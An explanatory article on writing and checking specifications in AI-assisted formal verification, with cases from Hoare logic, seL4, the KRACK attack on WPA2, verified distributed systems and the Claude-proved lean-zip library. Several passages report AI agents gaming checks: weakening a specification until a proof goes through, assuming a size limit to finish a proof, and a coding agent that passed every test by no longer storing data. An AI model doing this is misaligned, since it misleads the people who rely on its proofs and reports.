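# Writing and checking the specification in AI-assisted formal verification

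## What a program proof shows and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what it should. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Engineers have used such proofs on an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove. What people want from a program, its requirement, usually exists only in ordinary language or in their heads, so someone has to write a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. The proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures the requirement. Judging whether it does has become the main task left to people now that AI systems can write proofs quickly and cheaply.

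Specifications commonly take a form that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Textbooks now write it as {P} C {Q}, where C is the program. The precondition P states what the author assumes about the input, and the postcondition Q states what the author promises about the output. This means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

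The words "and C finishes" mean that a program that runs forever meets every such specification, because it never produces an output that could violate it. Hoare's own worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y until less than y remains, and he proved it correct with no precondition. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever, which doesn't contradict the proof. Hoare noted that the result holds "provided that the program successfully terminates", which has to be proved separately.

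### One sorting program, several specifications

Suppose a program receives a list of whole numbers and should return it sorted. A first specification might have no precondition and a single postcondition, "the output is in order". This means that for any two positions i < j in the output, the item at i is no larger than the item at j.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the postcondition, because an empty list has no pair of items to be out of order. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] also satisfies it. The specification is too weak, meaning it accepts some wrong behaviour.

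The fix is to add the condition "the output contains the same items as the input, equally often". The empty list now fails on the input [3, 1, 2], because 3 occurs once in the input but not in the output. Without "equally often", a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and pass. Together, the two conditions give the usual definition of sorting. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, an essay for general readers by Diminished Capacity, states it as an ordered list that is a permutation of the original.

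Few people would make the first mistake when specifying sorting, but experts have missed it in a problem that is only slightly harder. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but it never required the common items to be in the result, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

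Suppose next that someone adds a precondition to the sorting specification, requiring that every item in the input be smaller than the item after it and that some item occur twice. No list meets both conditions, because a steadily rising list cannot repeat an item. The specification now constrains the program only on inputs that do not exist, so any program satisfies it, including one that reverses its input or wipes the disk. Such a specification is called vacuous. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a long specification the two conflicting conditions may be hundreds of lines apart.

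Both errors have a common root in a rule that Hoare wrote down in the same paper. Once someone has proved {P} C {Q}, the program also meets every specification with a weaker postcondition or a stronger precondition. The rule is correct, and proofs rely on it constantly. It also means that anyone who gets stuck on a proof, human or machine, has an easy way out, which is to promise less or to assume more. *SpecRL* (2026) prints a specification that does both, for a function that should return the largest number in an array. Its postcondition permits any sufficiently large number, and its precondition shuts out empty arrays, which the program in fact handles. (The vocabulary can mislead here. A precondition that is too strong makes the specification as a whole too weak, because on the inputs it excludes every behaviour passes.)

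A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it rejects some correct behaviour. If "in order" means that each item is strictly smaller than the next, no program can sort [2, 2, 1], because the output must keep both 2s. *DafnyCert* (2026), a work on specifications in the programming language Dafny, calls a specification infeasible when some permitted input has no acceptable output. In a milder case, the requirement for a program that sorts records by date may allow records with the same date to appear in any order, while the specification requires them to keep their original order. Correct programs that reorder them then fail. Specifications that are too strong probably do less harm than weak ones, because the proof fails and someone investigates, though that person may then change correct code to fit a wrong specification.

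A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. If the comparison in the sorting example is reversed, the specification accepts only lists in descending order and rejects nearly all the right answers. *DafnyCert* counts a specification as strong when it permits exactly one output for each permitted input. The reversed specification is strong by that measure, even though it permits the wrong output. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but one wrong index made the specification describe removing the last, so code that removes the last element passes verification.

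The remaining error lies outside the specification. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, the machine or the surroundings, and the model may not match the real thing. Suppose a sorting program compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This works with the unlimited integers of mathematics, and a proof about them goes through. But a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger results commonly wrap round to negative numbers. With wraparound, subtracting −2,000,000,000 from 2,000,000,000 gives −294,967,296 instead of 4,000,000,000. The program then takes the larger number for the smaller and returns a list out of order, even though the specification is right and the proof is valid.

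Hoare saw this problem at the start. He listed three things a computer might do when a sum exceeds its largest number (stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero) and warned that properties proved under one rule might not hold on a machine that follows another. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) takes this into account. AI agents copied functions from the C code of the Python interpreter into Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, and included the C arithmetic that wraps round past 2^64. Because the theorems are about the copies, the agents ran each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. These tests give good evidence that the copies match the originals, but they don't prove it.

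### When a specification is faithful

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give the goal a compact form. Write Beh(R) for the set of behaviours that a requirement R allows, and Beh(S) for the set that a specification S allows. The specification is faithful when

Beh(S) = Beh(R).

For sorting, a behaviour is a pair of an input and an output. The specification is too weak if Beh(S) contains a pair that Beh(R) does not, such as the input [3, 1, 2] with the empty list as output. It is too strong if Beh(R) contains a pair that Beh(S) does not. If the specification is vacuous, Beh(S) contains every possible pair. Beh(S) and Beh(R) can be equal even when the model is wrong, so that the program that runs differs from the one in the proof.

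Verification shows that a program meets its specification, meaning that everything the program does lies inside Beh(S). Validation shows that the specification correctly expresses the requirement. The difference is clearest when the program is wrong. A faithful specification should then make verification fail, which is why Wang and colleagues warn that a pass is "not always a success signal". Deriving the specification from the code, as AI tools often do, risks copying the code's mistakes into it, and the proof then succeeds because the program and the specification share the same bug.

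Researchers also call specifications "sound" and "complete", but they disagree about which is which, so "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer terms. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), which is about autoformalization (the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal statement), uses "sound" for a formula that admits no unintended behaviour.

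Validation has no equivalent of a proof because Beh(R) depends on what somebody meant, whereas both sides of a verification problem are formal objects. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader returns [1, 2, 3, 4] and another returns [1, 3, 4], removing the 2s entirely. Only the person who made the request can say which result was intended. Gernot Heiser helped build seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, likewise writes that people's expectations of a specification are informal and therefore beyond formal verification. His team got closer to checking those expectations by proving further properties of the specification, including that the kernel can keep one program's data confidential from another. Someone must still read and approve the formal statement of each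 property, but each statement concerns only one aspect of the system.

The equation Beh(S) = Beh(R) also assumes that there is a definite Beh(R) to match, which is doubtful for much software. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries are unusual in having clean specifications, and that nobody could write a coherent one for a web browser or a word processor. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF format and found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly broken, because every PDF reader repairs faulty files in its own way. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some odd behaviour, they often answer that they have never thought about it, so someone has to decide what the requirement is before a specification can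 be faithful to it.

### Why a machine catches a wrong proof but not a wrong specification

A proof about a sorting program has to cover lists of every length, so it cannot work through cases one by one. Insertion sort, for example, puts each item in turn into its place among the items before it. The proof shows that after k rounds, the first k items are in order and the list as a whole still contains the original items. This statement is true after the first round because a single item is always in order. If it is true after k rounds, inserting the next item keeps it true. When k reaches the length of the list, the statement becomes the postcondition.

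In a formal proof, every step of this kind must be an instance of a stated rule. Hoare's proof for his division program has twelve lines, each with the name of the axiom or rule that justifies it, and comparing a line with its rule takes no insight. A proof checker is a program that makes these comparisons and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It can be small because it does not have to find proofs. This makes it well suited to checking proofs written by AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that it hardly matters if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

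Checkers do have bugs. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, the kind that can let a false statement through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read such claims, still treats Lean code as an important signal but asks for additional tests when an AI wrote it. Checker bugs are rare, however, and once someone finds one, the developers can fix it for everyone. A more common problem is that the checked theorem is not the one the reader has in mind. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to a passage of the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of those 290 do not even state the paper's main theorem in Lean, though OpenAI had never claimed that they did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code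 is a corollary from the fifth section.

The checker receives a statement and a proof of that statement, but not the requirement the statement is meant to express. It therefore accepts a valid proof even if the statement contains a wrong index, a missing condition or a contradictory precondition.

Trying to prove that code meets its specification can expose mistakes in the specification where the two disagree. During the original work on seL4, NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation behind it, counted about 150 bugs in the specification, roughly as many as in the design and in the C code. If the code and the specification contain the same mistake, the proof attempt won't expose it.

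### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the checker, the specification and the model. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) were unusually open about the rest of their trusted base. They assumed the correctness of the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware, processor cache management and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code.

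Engineers can shorten this list. Heiser reports that a separate tool now proves that the compiled seL4 program matches the meaning the proof gives to the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof still depends on the hardware, and its guarantee no longer holds if a chip departs from its published description or an attacker physically disturbs its memory. The formal descriptions of processors also leave out how long each instruction takes, so the proof cannot rule out an attacker who learns secrets by timing the machine. Diminished Capacity describes a similar problem with encryption devices. Nobody had thought to specify what their time and power use could reveal, so a device could compute every output correctly and still give away the key through either one.

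Klein and colleagues accepted the objection that a proof of this kind only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They replied that the specification is a third the size of the C code, uses simpler concepts and excludes whole classes of error, such as crashes and endless loops. The record of CompCert, a verified C compiler, supports their argument. Diminished Capacity recounts that researchers who fed randomly generated programs to C compilers found very large numbers of bugs in the popular ones and very few in CompCert, none of which were in the part that the proof covers. A proof removes errors from the area it covers about as thoroughly as any method in engineering, and the remaining errors are concentrated in the trusted base.

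### The price of a proof

For decades, program proofs were rare because they took so much work. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof ran to 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Kleppmann calculates that each line of the program required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. The proof covered only part of the kernel, 7,500 lines according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4. Writing the specification took about four person-months, a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof.

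In June 2026, Lean (2026) reported that a researcher working with Anthropic's model Claude had verified the borrow checker of the Move programming language in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. The borrow checker controls how programs share data. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had described machine-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

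In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that the difficulty would move to the specification. He considered this progress because a specification is far quicker to write than a proof. Galois expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck because they have nothing precise to prove about other software. It writes, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Leaving the proof to an AI may also let bugs in the specification go unnoticed. seL4's builders found the 150 or so bugs in its specification because people spent years checking it line by line against the code. An AI that finds a mismatch between the two may report it, or it may change the specification until the proof succeeds, and the checker will accept the result either way.

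## The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure and then attacked

WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2) has encrypted traffic on Wi-Fi networks since 2004. In 2005, researchers at Stanford published a proof that its central part, the four-way handshake, is secure. In 2017, two Belgian researchers showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt WPA2 traffic. They found no mistake in the proof, but the description of the handshake it relied on and the specification both left out the same step.

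### From a shared secret to encrypted traffic

The handshake takes place when a device such as a laptop (the client) joins a network through a router (the access point). Both already hold a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in four messages:

1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client chooses its own random number and computes the session key from the two numbers and the shared secret. It sends its number to the access point, with a check code that only someone who has the session key can compute.
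3. The access point computes the same session key, verifies the check code and replies with a check code of its own. This message also carries the group key, which protects broadcasts to all devices on the network.
4. The client confirms.

The Wi-Fi standard distinguishes deriving a key from installing it, as Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) explain in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. After deriving the session key, a device must install it before encrypting with it. The client installs the key after receiving message 3, and the access point installs it after receiving message 4. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to its starting value.

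WPA2 uses the counter to encrypt each packet differently. The sender computes a string of bits, called the keystream, from the key and the current counter value, and flips each bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. The receiver computes the same keystream and flips those bits back. Because the counter goes up by one with every packet, each packet gets a new keystream. If the counter returns to an earlier value under the same key, two packets get the same keystream. If that keystream is 0110, for example, the packet 1010 becomes 1100 and the packet 0011 becomes 0101. The encrypted packets differ in the first and last positions, exactly where the originals differ. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one original can therefore work out the other without learning the key.

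### What the Stanford group proved

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) used a logic designed for security protocols to prove two main properties of the handshake in IEEE 802.11i, the technical standard behind WPA2. Key secrecy means that only the client and the access point ever possess the session key. Session authentication means, roughly, that an attacker can get either side to complete the handshake only by faithfully passing on the other side's messages.

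According to Sundararajan's slides *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (2008), the attacker in the proof's model could read, delete and reorder every message on the network and send new ones, but could not break the encryption.

The proof was modular, with a separate part for each stage of joining a network. Mitchell (2006), a co-author of the proof, explains in *Network Security Protocols* that the postconditions of the login stage imply the preconditions of the handshake, and the postconditions of the handshake imply the preconditions of the stage that renews the group key. Mitchell also lists data encryption as a fourth stage, but the proof covers only the other three. WPA2's main encryption scheme had its own security proof. The scheme is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this.

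Confidence in the result was high. Sundararajan's slides conclude that "802.11i is secure" and "safe under error handling". *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* used a different framework and also found the handshake secure.

### The same key, installed twice

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if the client's confirmation does not arrive. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) found that the client then installs the same session key again. This resets the counter, so the next packets reuse old keystreams. An attacker can cause this by holding back the confirmation, in an attack that became known as KRACK.

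Every device Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. An attacker could decrypt packets and replay old ones under the most widely used encryption scheme, and could also forge new ones under two alternative schemes. Traffic with its own encryption, such as traffic to secure websites, kept that protection. Android 6.0 was the worst affected because it installed an all-zero key when message 3 arrived again, which gave its traffic practically no protection. They estimated that 31.2% of Android phones had this flaw.

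The 2005 theorem remained true. Vanhoef and Piessens checked its properties and found that their attack violated none of them. The attacker never learns the session key, so key secrecy holds. The handshake completes only because the attacker passes on genuine messages, so session authentication holds too. Even the Android flaw does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the key that the two sides negotiated, not the key of zeros.

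### A weak specification and an incomplete model

Two of the four kinds of error apply here. The specification was too weak, because people want WPA2 to keep their traffic private, and a secret key does not achieve that if the device uses it wrongly. The model was also wrong, because it did not define when a device installs the key, and Vanhoef and Piessens blame this omission. The specification was not vacuous, because real handshakes satisfy its assumptions, and there is no sign that it was too strong.

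Correcting only one of these errors would not have exposed the flaw. Cremers and colleagues describe the 2005 model as a straight line, without the loops that let a real device repeat a step. If the Stanford group had added the property that no device installs the same key twice, they would have proved it, because message 3 arrives only once in a straight-line model, but it would have been false of real devices. If they had instead added key installation and repeated messages to the model but kept their two original properties, they would still have proved both, because the model treated the encryption as unbreakable regardless of the counter. Cremers and colleagues count the missing loops, the missing counters and the missing properties of the encryption as three separate simplifications, any one of which was enough to hide the attack.

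### Could a careful reader have seen it?

There is a good case that someone could have caught the flaw earlier. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i* (2005), which He and Mitchell published nine months before the proof they co-wrote, states the condition that later failed. It says that a counter value "will never repeat for the same TK", the TK being the part of the session key that encrypts data. He and Mitchell reasoned that the counter was too long to run out and that it restarted "for every fresh TK". But it restarts every time a key is installed, even if the key is not fresh. Anyone who had asked what makes a device install a key, and how often that can happen, would have been close to the flaw. The danger was also familiar from WEP, WPA2's broken predecessor. Vanhoef and Piessens recall that some WEP network cards reset their counter to zero whenever they restarted.

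But the people who missed it were careful readers. In the same work, He and Mitchell showed that an attacker could block the handshake by interfering with message 1, and the standards group adopted their repair. The two researchers had evidently thought about messages that arrive more than once, but they did not pursue what a second message 3 would do. The standard explained how a client should process certain handshake messages but not when, and only a later amendment included a diagram showing the loop. Sundararajan's slide on error handling lists failures of whole stages, such as a handshake that times out, but not the repetition of a single message. A reader who saw the words "safe under error handling" had little reason to look further.

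The developers of wpa_supplicant, the Linux program that Android's Wi-Fi client is based on, had already fixed the bug that produced the key of zeros in a new version. They had considered only messages lost to background noise, not an attacker, so they did not treat the bug as a security problem, and older versions never received the fix.

Vanhoef (2017), in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, recounts being asked at a doctoral defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was "Seems so! No attacks in 14 years & proven secure." The doubt came from a line of source code that installs a key, and from asking what would happen if the program ran that line again. Vanhoef and Piessens write that they noticed the mismatch between real code and the formal model only by reading the code. They add that a proof can do harm if it makes people less interested in auditing the programs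 it covers.

Comparing the model with the standard would not always have been enough either. For a related handshake, used when a device moves between access points, the standard prescribes a safe moment to install the key. Most implementations installed it later and were vulnerable.

An omission is harder to spot than a wrong index or a reversed comparison because the text itself contains no error. The properties in the 2005 specification were desirable and correctly stated. Closer reading would probably not have revealed that one was missing, because a reader needed another source for what should be there, such as the program's code or the conditions that the encryption scheme depends on.

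### The repair and the 2020 analysis

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed two repairs. A device could avoid resetting the counter when the key it is about to install is already in use, or it could install the session key only once per handshake. They modelled the second repair in a model checker, a tool that examines every state a model can reach, and proved that the client always generates a fresh key between two installations. They warned that their own model might not match real devices.

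The caution proved justified in 2018, when they published new variants of the attack that got around both their earlier countermeasures and a slightly different one that the standards body had adopted. Some variants exploited a power-saving sleep mode, which looks irrelevant to security. When a device wakes up, the access point sends it the current group key, and the device installs it. Cremers and colleagues quote their conclusion that "preventing key reinstallations is harder than expected".

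Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. They treated key installation as a separate event and gave every encrypted packet a counter value. They included the loops in which devices resend and reprocess messages, along with the group key and sleep mode. They also modelled a queue of outgoing messages, because a device may write a message before it installs a new key and encrypt it afterwards. The model allowed any number of clients and access points to run any number of sessions.

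They also stopped assuming that encryption is unbreakable. In their model, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and the same counter value learns the key. In reality, such a repeat usually exposes messages but not the key. The stronger assumption turns the misuse of a counter into a violation of key secrecy, which the prover can detect.

The secrecy property for the client then takes roughly this form:

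Installed(client, k) and the shared secret behind k is not compromised ⇒ the attacker never knows k.

This property is very close to the key secrecy proved in 2005. Most of the difference lies in the models, so someone who compared only the two theorems would hardly guess that one rules out KRACK and the other doesn't. Cremers and colleagues therefore checked their model against known attacks. When they removed the countermeasures, the model exhibited the key reinstallation attacks. Such a check is much better evidence for a model than a successful proof alone, although it covers only attacks that are already known.

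They proved that, with two countermeasures in place, the session key and the group key stay secret and the two sides of the handshake authenticate each other. A client must not reset the counter of a key that is currently installed, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis consists of about 70 lemmas (intermediate theorems), and Tamarin takes around two hours to prove the ones that need no manual help. Nearly all of that time goes to two lemmas showing that neither side reuses a counter value, a condition that earlier proofs had left out.

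Cremers and colleagues say they neither proved nor refuted that a client can still reinstall a group key, which might let an attacker replay broadcasts. Their model also leaves out mistakes in individual products. One such mistake, Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after the client had been disconnected. It does not invalidate their analysis of the standard, because these chips did not behave as expected under the standard.

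## Bugs found in verified distributed systems and a verified compression library

The Stanford proof was about a description of the Wi-Fi handshake, not the programs in real devices. Other projects have proved properties of the code that actually runs, with a computer checking every step of the proof. When researchers looked for bugs in such programs, they found some every time, but few in the parts the proofs covered.

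### Sixteen bugs in three systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol that keeps the copies in agreement even if messages arrive late, twice or never. These protocols are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single server. The third, Chapar, is a data store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect, such as a reply, can also see its cause, such as the message it answers.

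Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 in all:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified code at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
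| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs found there made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim tried to read a client's whole request with a single call to the operating system, and it failed when the request arrived in pieces. It also discarded its old saved state before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers used a transport that can drop and repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite new data with old, so that a client saw a reply but not the message it answered, which causal consistency forbids.

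One of the 11 bugs does not fit the label well. A Verdi function that collects missing updates for a server that has fallen behind ran out of memory when the gap exceeded 500,000 requests. The function came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The worst tool bug let IronFleet's build program report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The build program read only the first message in the verifier's output and missed a second one, which reported that the prover had crashed. IronFleet's bundled prover crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. All the serious tool bugs were outside the components that reason about proofs.

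### A request that runs twice

The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. Suppose a client sends a server a request to add 1 to a counter, and the reply gets lost. The client cannot distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends the request again. The server should detect the repeat and not add 1 twice, which it can do if each client numbers its requests.

IronFleet's released server handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for repeated requests by changing seven lines of code, and the server still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example application, a counter, and proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value. A programmer who later removed the check by accident would therefore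 have got no warning from verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this. Their theorem promised linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers acts like one server handling requests one at a time. They did not take the term to cover repeated requests, which the application could filter out itself, and they added a comment to the code clarifying this. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to run each request exactly once. No proof could settle the disagreement, because it is about what the requirement should be. Fonseca and colleagues also say the missing guarantee was not obvious to them at first, even though they were reading the specification to look for faults.

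Chapar's specification bug was a slip in a test program. The program should have checked that anyone who sees the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo that goes with it, but it checked the post instead of the photo. Because the program reaches this check only when the post reads "Uploaded", the condition was always true and the verifier reported no error.

To find gaps like IronFleet's automatically, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the disabled code may do something useful that the specification does not require. On three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap, and it relied on a developer to choose the functions. The method helps find omissions, which are hard to spot by reading, but only when the code already does what the specification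 fails to require. It would not have exposed the Wi-Fi flaw. The vulnerable devices had no protection against reinstalling a key, so the tool would have had nothing to disable.

### Random programs against C compilers

Six years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had tested compilers in a similar way in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority's was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Each compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

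Six of the mistranslations found in CompCert, the verified compiler, came from its front end. This stage reads the source code, and it had no proof at that time. One mistranslation involved comparing −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1. CompCert treated both as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 and reverses the answer.

Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the 16-bit field for it cannot hold a number below −32,768. The proof was valid but allowed this nonexistent instruction because the model left out the limit. The developers had omitted it because they expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers. It did, so no wrong program resulted.

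Csmith mainly targets the middle stage of a compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found errors in this stage in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, they could no longer find a program that CompCert's development version mistranslated, despite using about six years of processor time. Csmith does not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so this result covers only part of C. Diminished Capacity mentions a later round of random testing that again found no bugs in the newest versions.

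### What the two studies say for and against proofs

Both studies found that proofs had removed the errors that are usually hardest to avoid. Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs, among other kinds, for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs. They also sampled one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified distributed systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. They explain the difference by arguing that a verified component fails only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or tools that lets the first go undetected.

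The bugs are evidence against what people infer from the word "verified". Verdi's users cared whether the server stayed up, and it crashed in ways that its proof did not cover. Both groups conclude that verified software still needs testing, especially where proved and unproved code meet. Fonseca and colleagues' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

Neither study shows that the proofs were worth the effort. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. That objection was serious when a proof took person-years. It weakens as AI reduces the work a proof takes, though AI also makes more thorough testing possible.

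The guarantees from proofs can accumulate over time, an advantage that a comparison at a single moment misses. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the faulty part of the front end. Diminished Capacity calls verification a ratchet because a property, once stated and proved, stays secure as long as someone maintains the proof.

### A compression library with a proof by Claude

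The compression library lean-zip shows how little effort such a proof can now take. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes its origin in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about the code, and began work on a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first.

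The central theorem is a round-trip property. For every compression level, and for all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte),

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

De Moura explains that the size limit, which has nothing to do with compression, bounds the "fuel" Claude used in constructing the proof, and that Claude picked a limit large enough for the proof to go through. A human engineer would probably have removed it. Claude got past a difficulty by assuming more, an easy option that Hoare's rule doesn't prevent, though the extra assumption here is visible and mild.

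Even a mild precondition tends to disappear when people describe the result. In *Lean*, the slides for a March 2026 talk, de Moura (2026) wrote that the code was proved correct "For every possible input." The theorem excluded large files, and "correct" meant only that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. Keles argues that readers used to trust researchers not to prove something trivial, because verification had to meet a high standard and researchers' reputations depended on it. That trust is harder to justify now that AI has enormously increased the amount of software that people call verified.

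### A compressor that changes nothing

If compress returns its input unchanged at every level, and decompress does the same, then decompress(compress(data, level)) equals data, and the central theorem holds without any size limit. wal.sh's *Lean 4 Codec Proofs* includes this case, and the proof takes one step because the two sides are identical by definition. The theorem also holds if both functions reverse the data, or if compress writes every byte twice and decompress drops every second byte, even though the compressed output is then twice the size of the input.

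Adding a postcondition that the output must be shorter than the input would not fix the specification, because no program could then meet it. There are 256ⁿ possible inputs of n bytes but only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 possible shorter outputs, so some inputs would have to share an output, and the decompressor could not restore them all. Real compressors shorten the kinds of data that people tend to store and slightly lengthen some of the rest. The amount of compression depends on the data, so engineers measure it instead of proving it.

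The file format can be specified exactly. Users expect other programs to open the files that lean-zip writes, and they expect lean-zip to open files from elsewhere. The round trip guarantees neither. If the compressor and the decompressor both confused the same two codes, the round trip would still succeed, but lean-zip would be incompatible with other programs. An earlier project by Senjak (2018) went further. It turned the standard for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, into a formal specification, tested that specification, and also proved the round trip.

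The lean-zip project proves more than its central theorem. De Moura lists round-trip proofs for DEFLATE on its own and for the gzip format. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, also describes proofs about Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes, and about the checksum that detects damaged data. These proofs concern real parts of the format, which a compressor that left its input unchanged would not contain. zlib's test suite is an important separate check of overall agreement with other software.

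This matters more once AI agents start to optimise the code. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) reports that agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster and that Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust, though other libraries were faster. If an agent were judged only on speed and on whether decompression returned the original data, it would do best by not compressing at all. A week earlier, Lorica had written about a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the changed database passed every test.

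### Where lean-zip failed

In April 2026 kirancodes had a Claude agent test lean-zip with fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs do not cover.

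One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. A 156-byte file that gave its size as several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then. It did not make the round-trip theorem false. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that trusting a Lean proof requires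 trusting only the kernel, the small part that checks it. But anyone who runs the program also has to trust the runtime.

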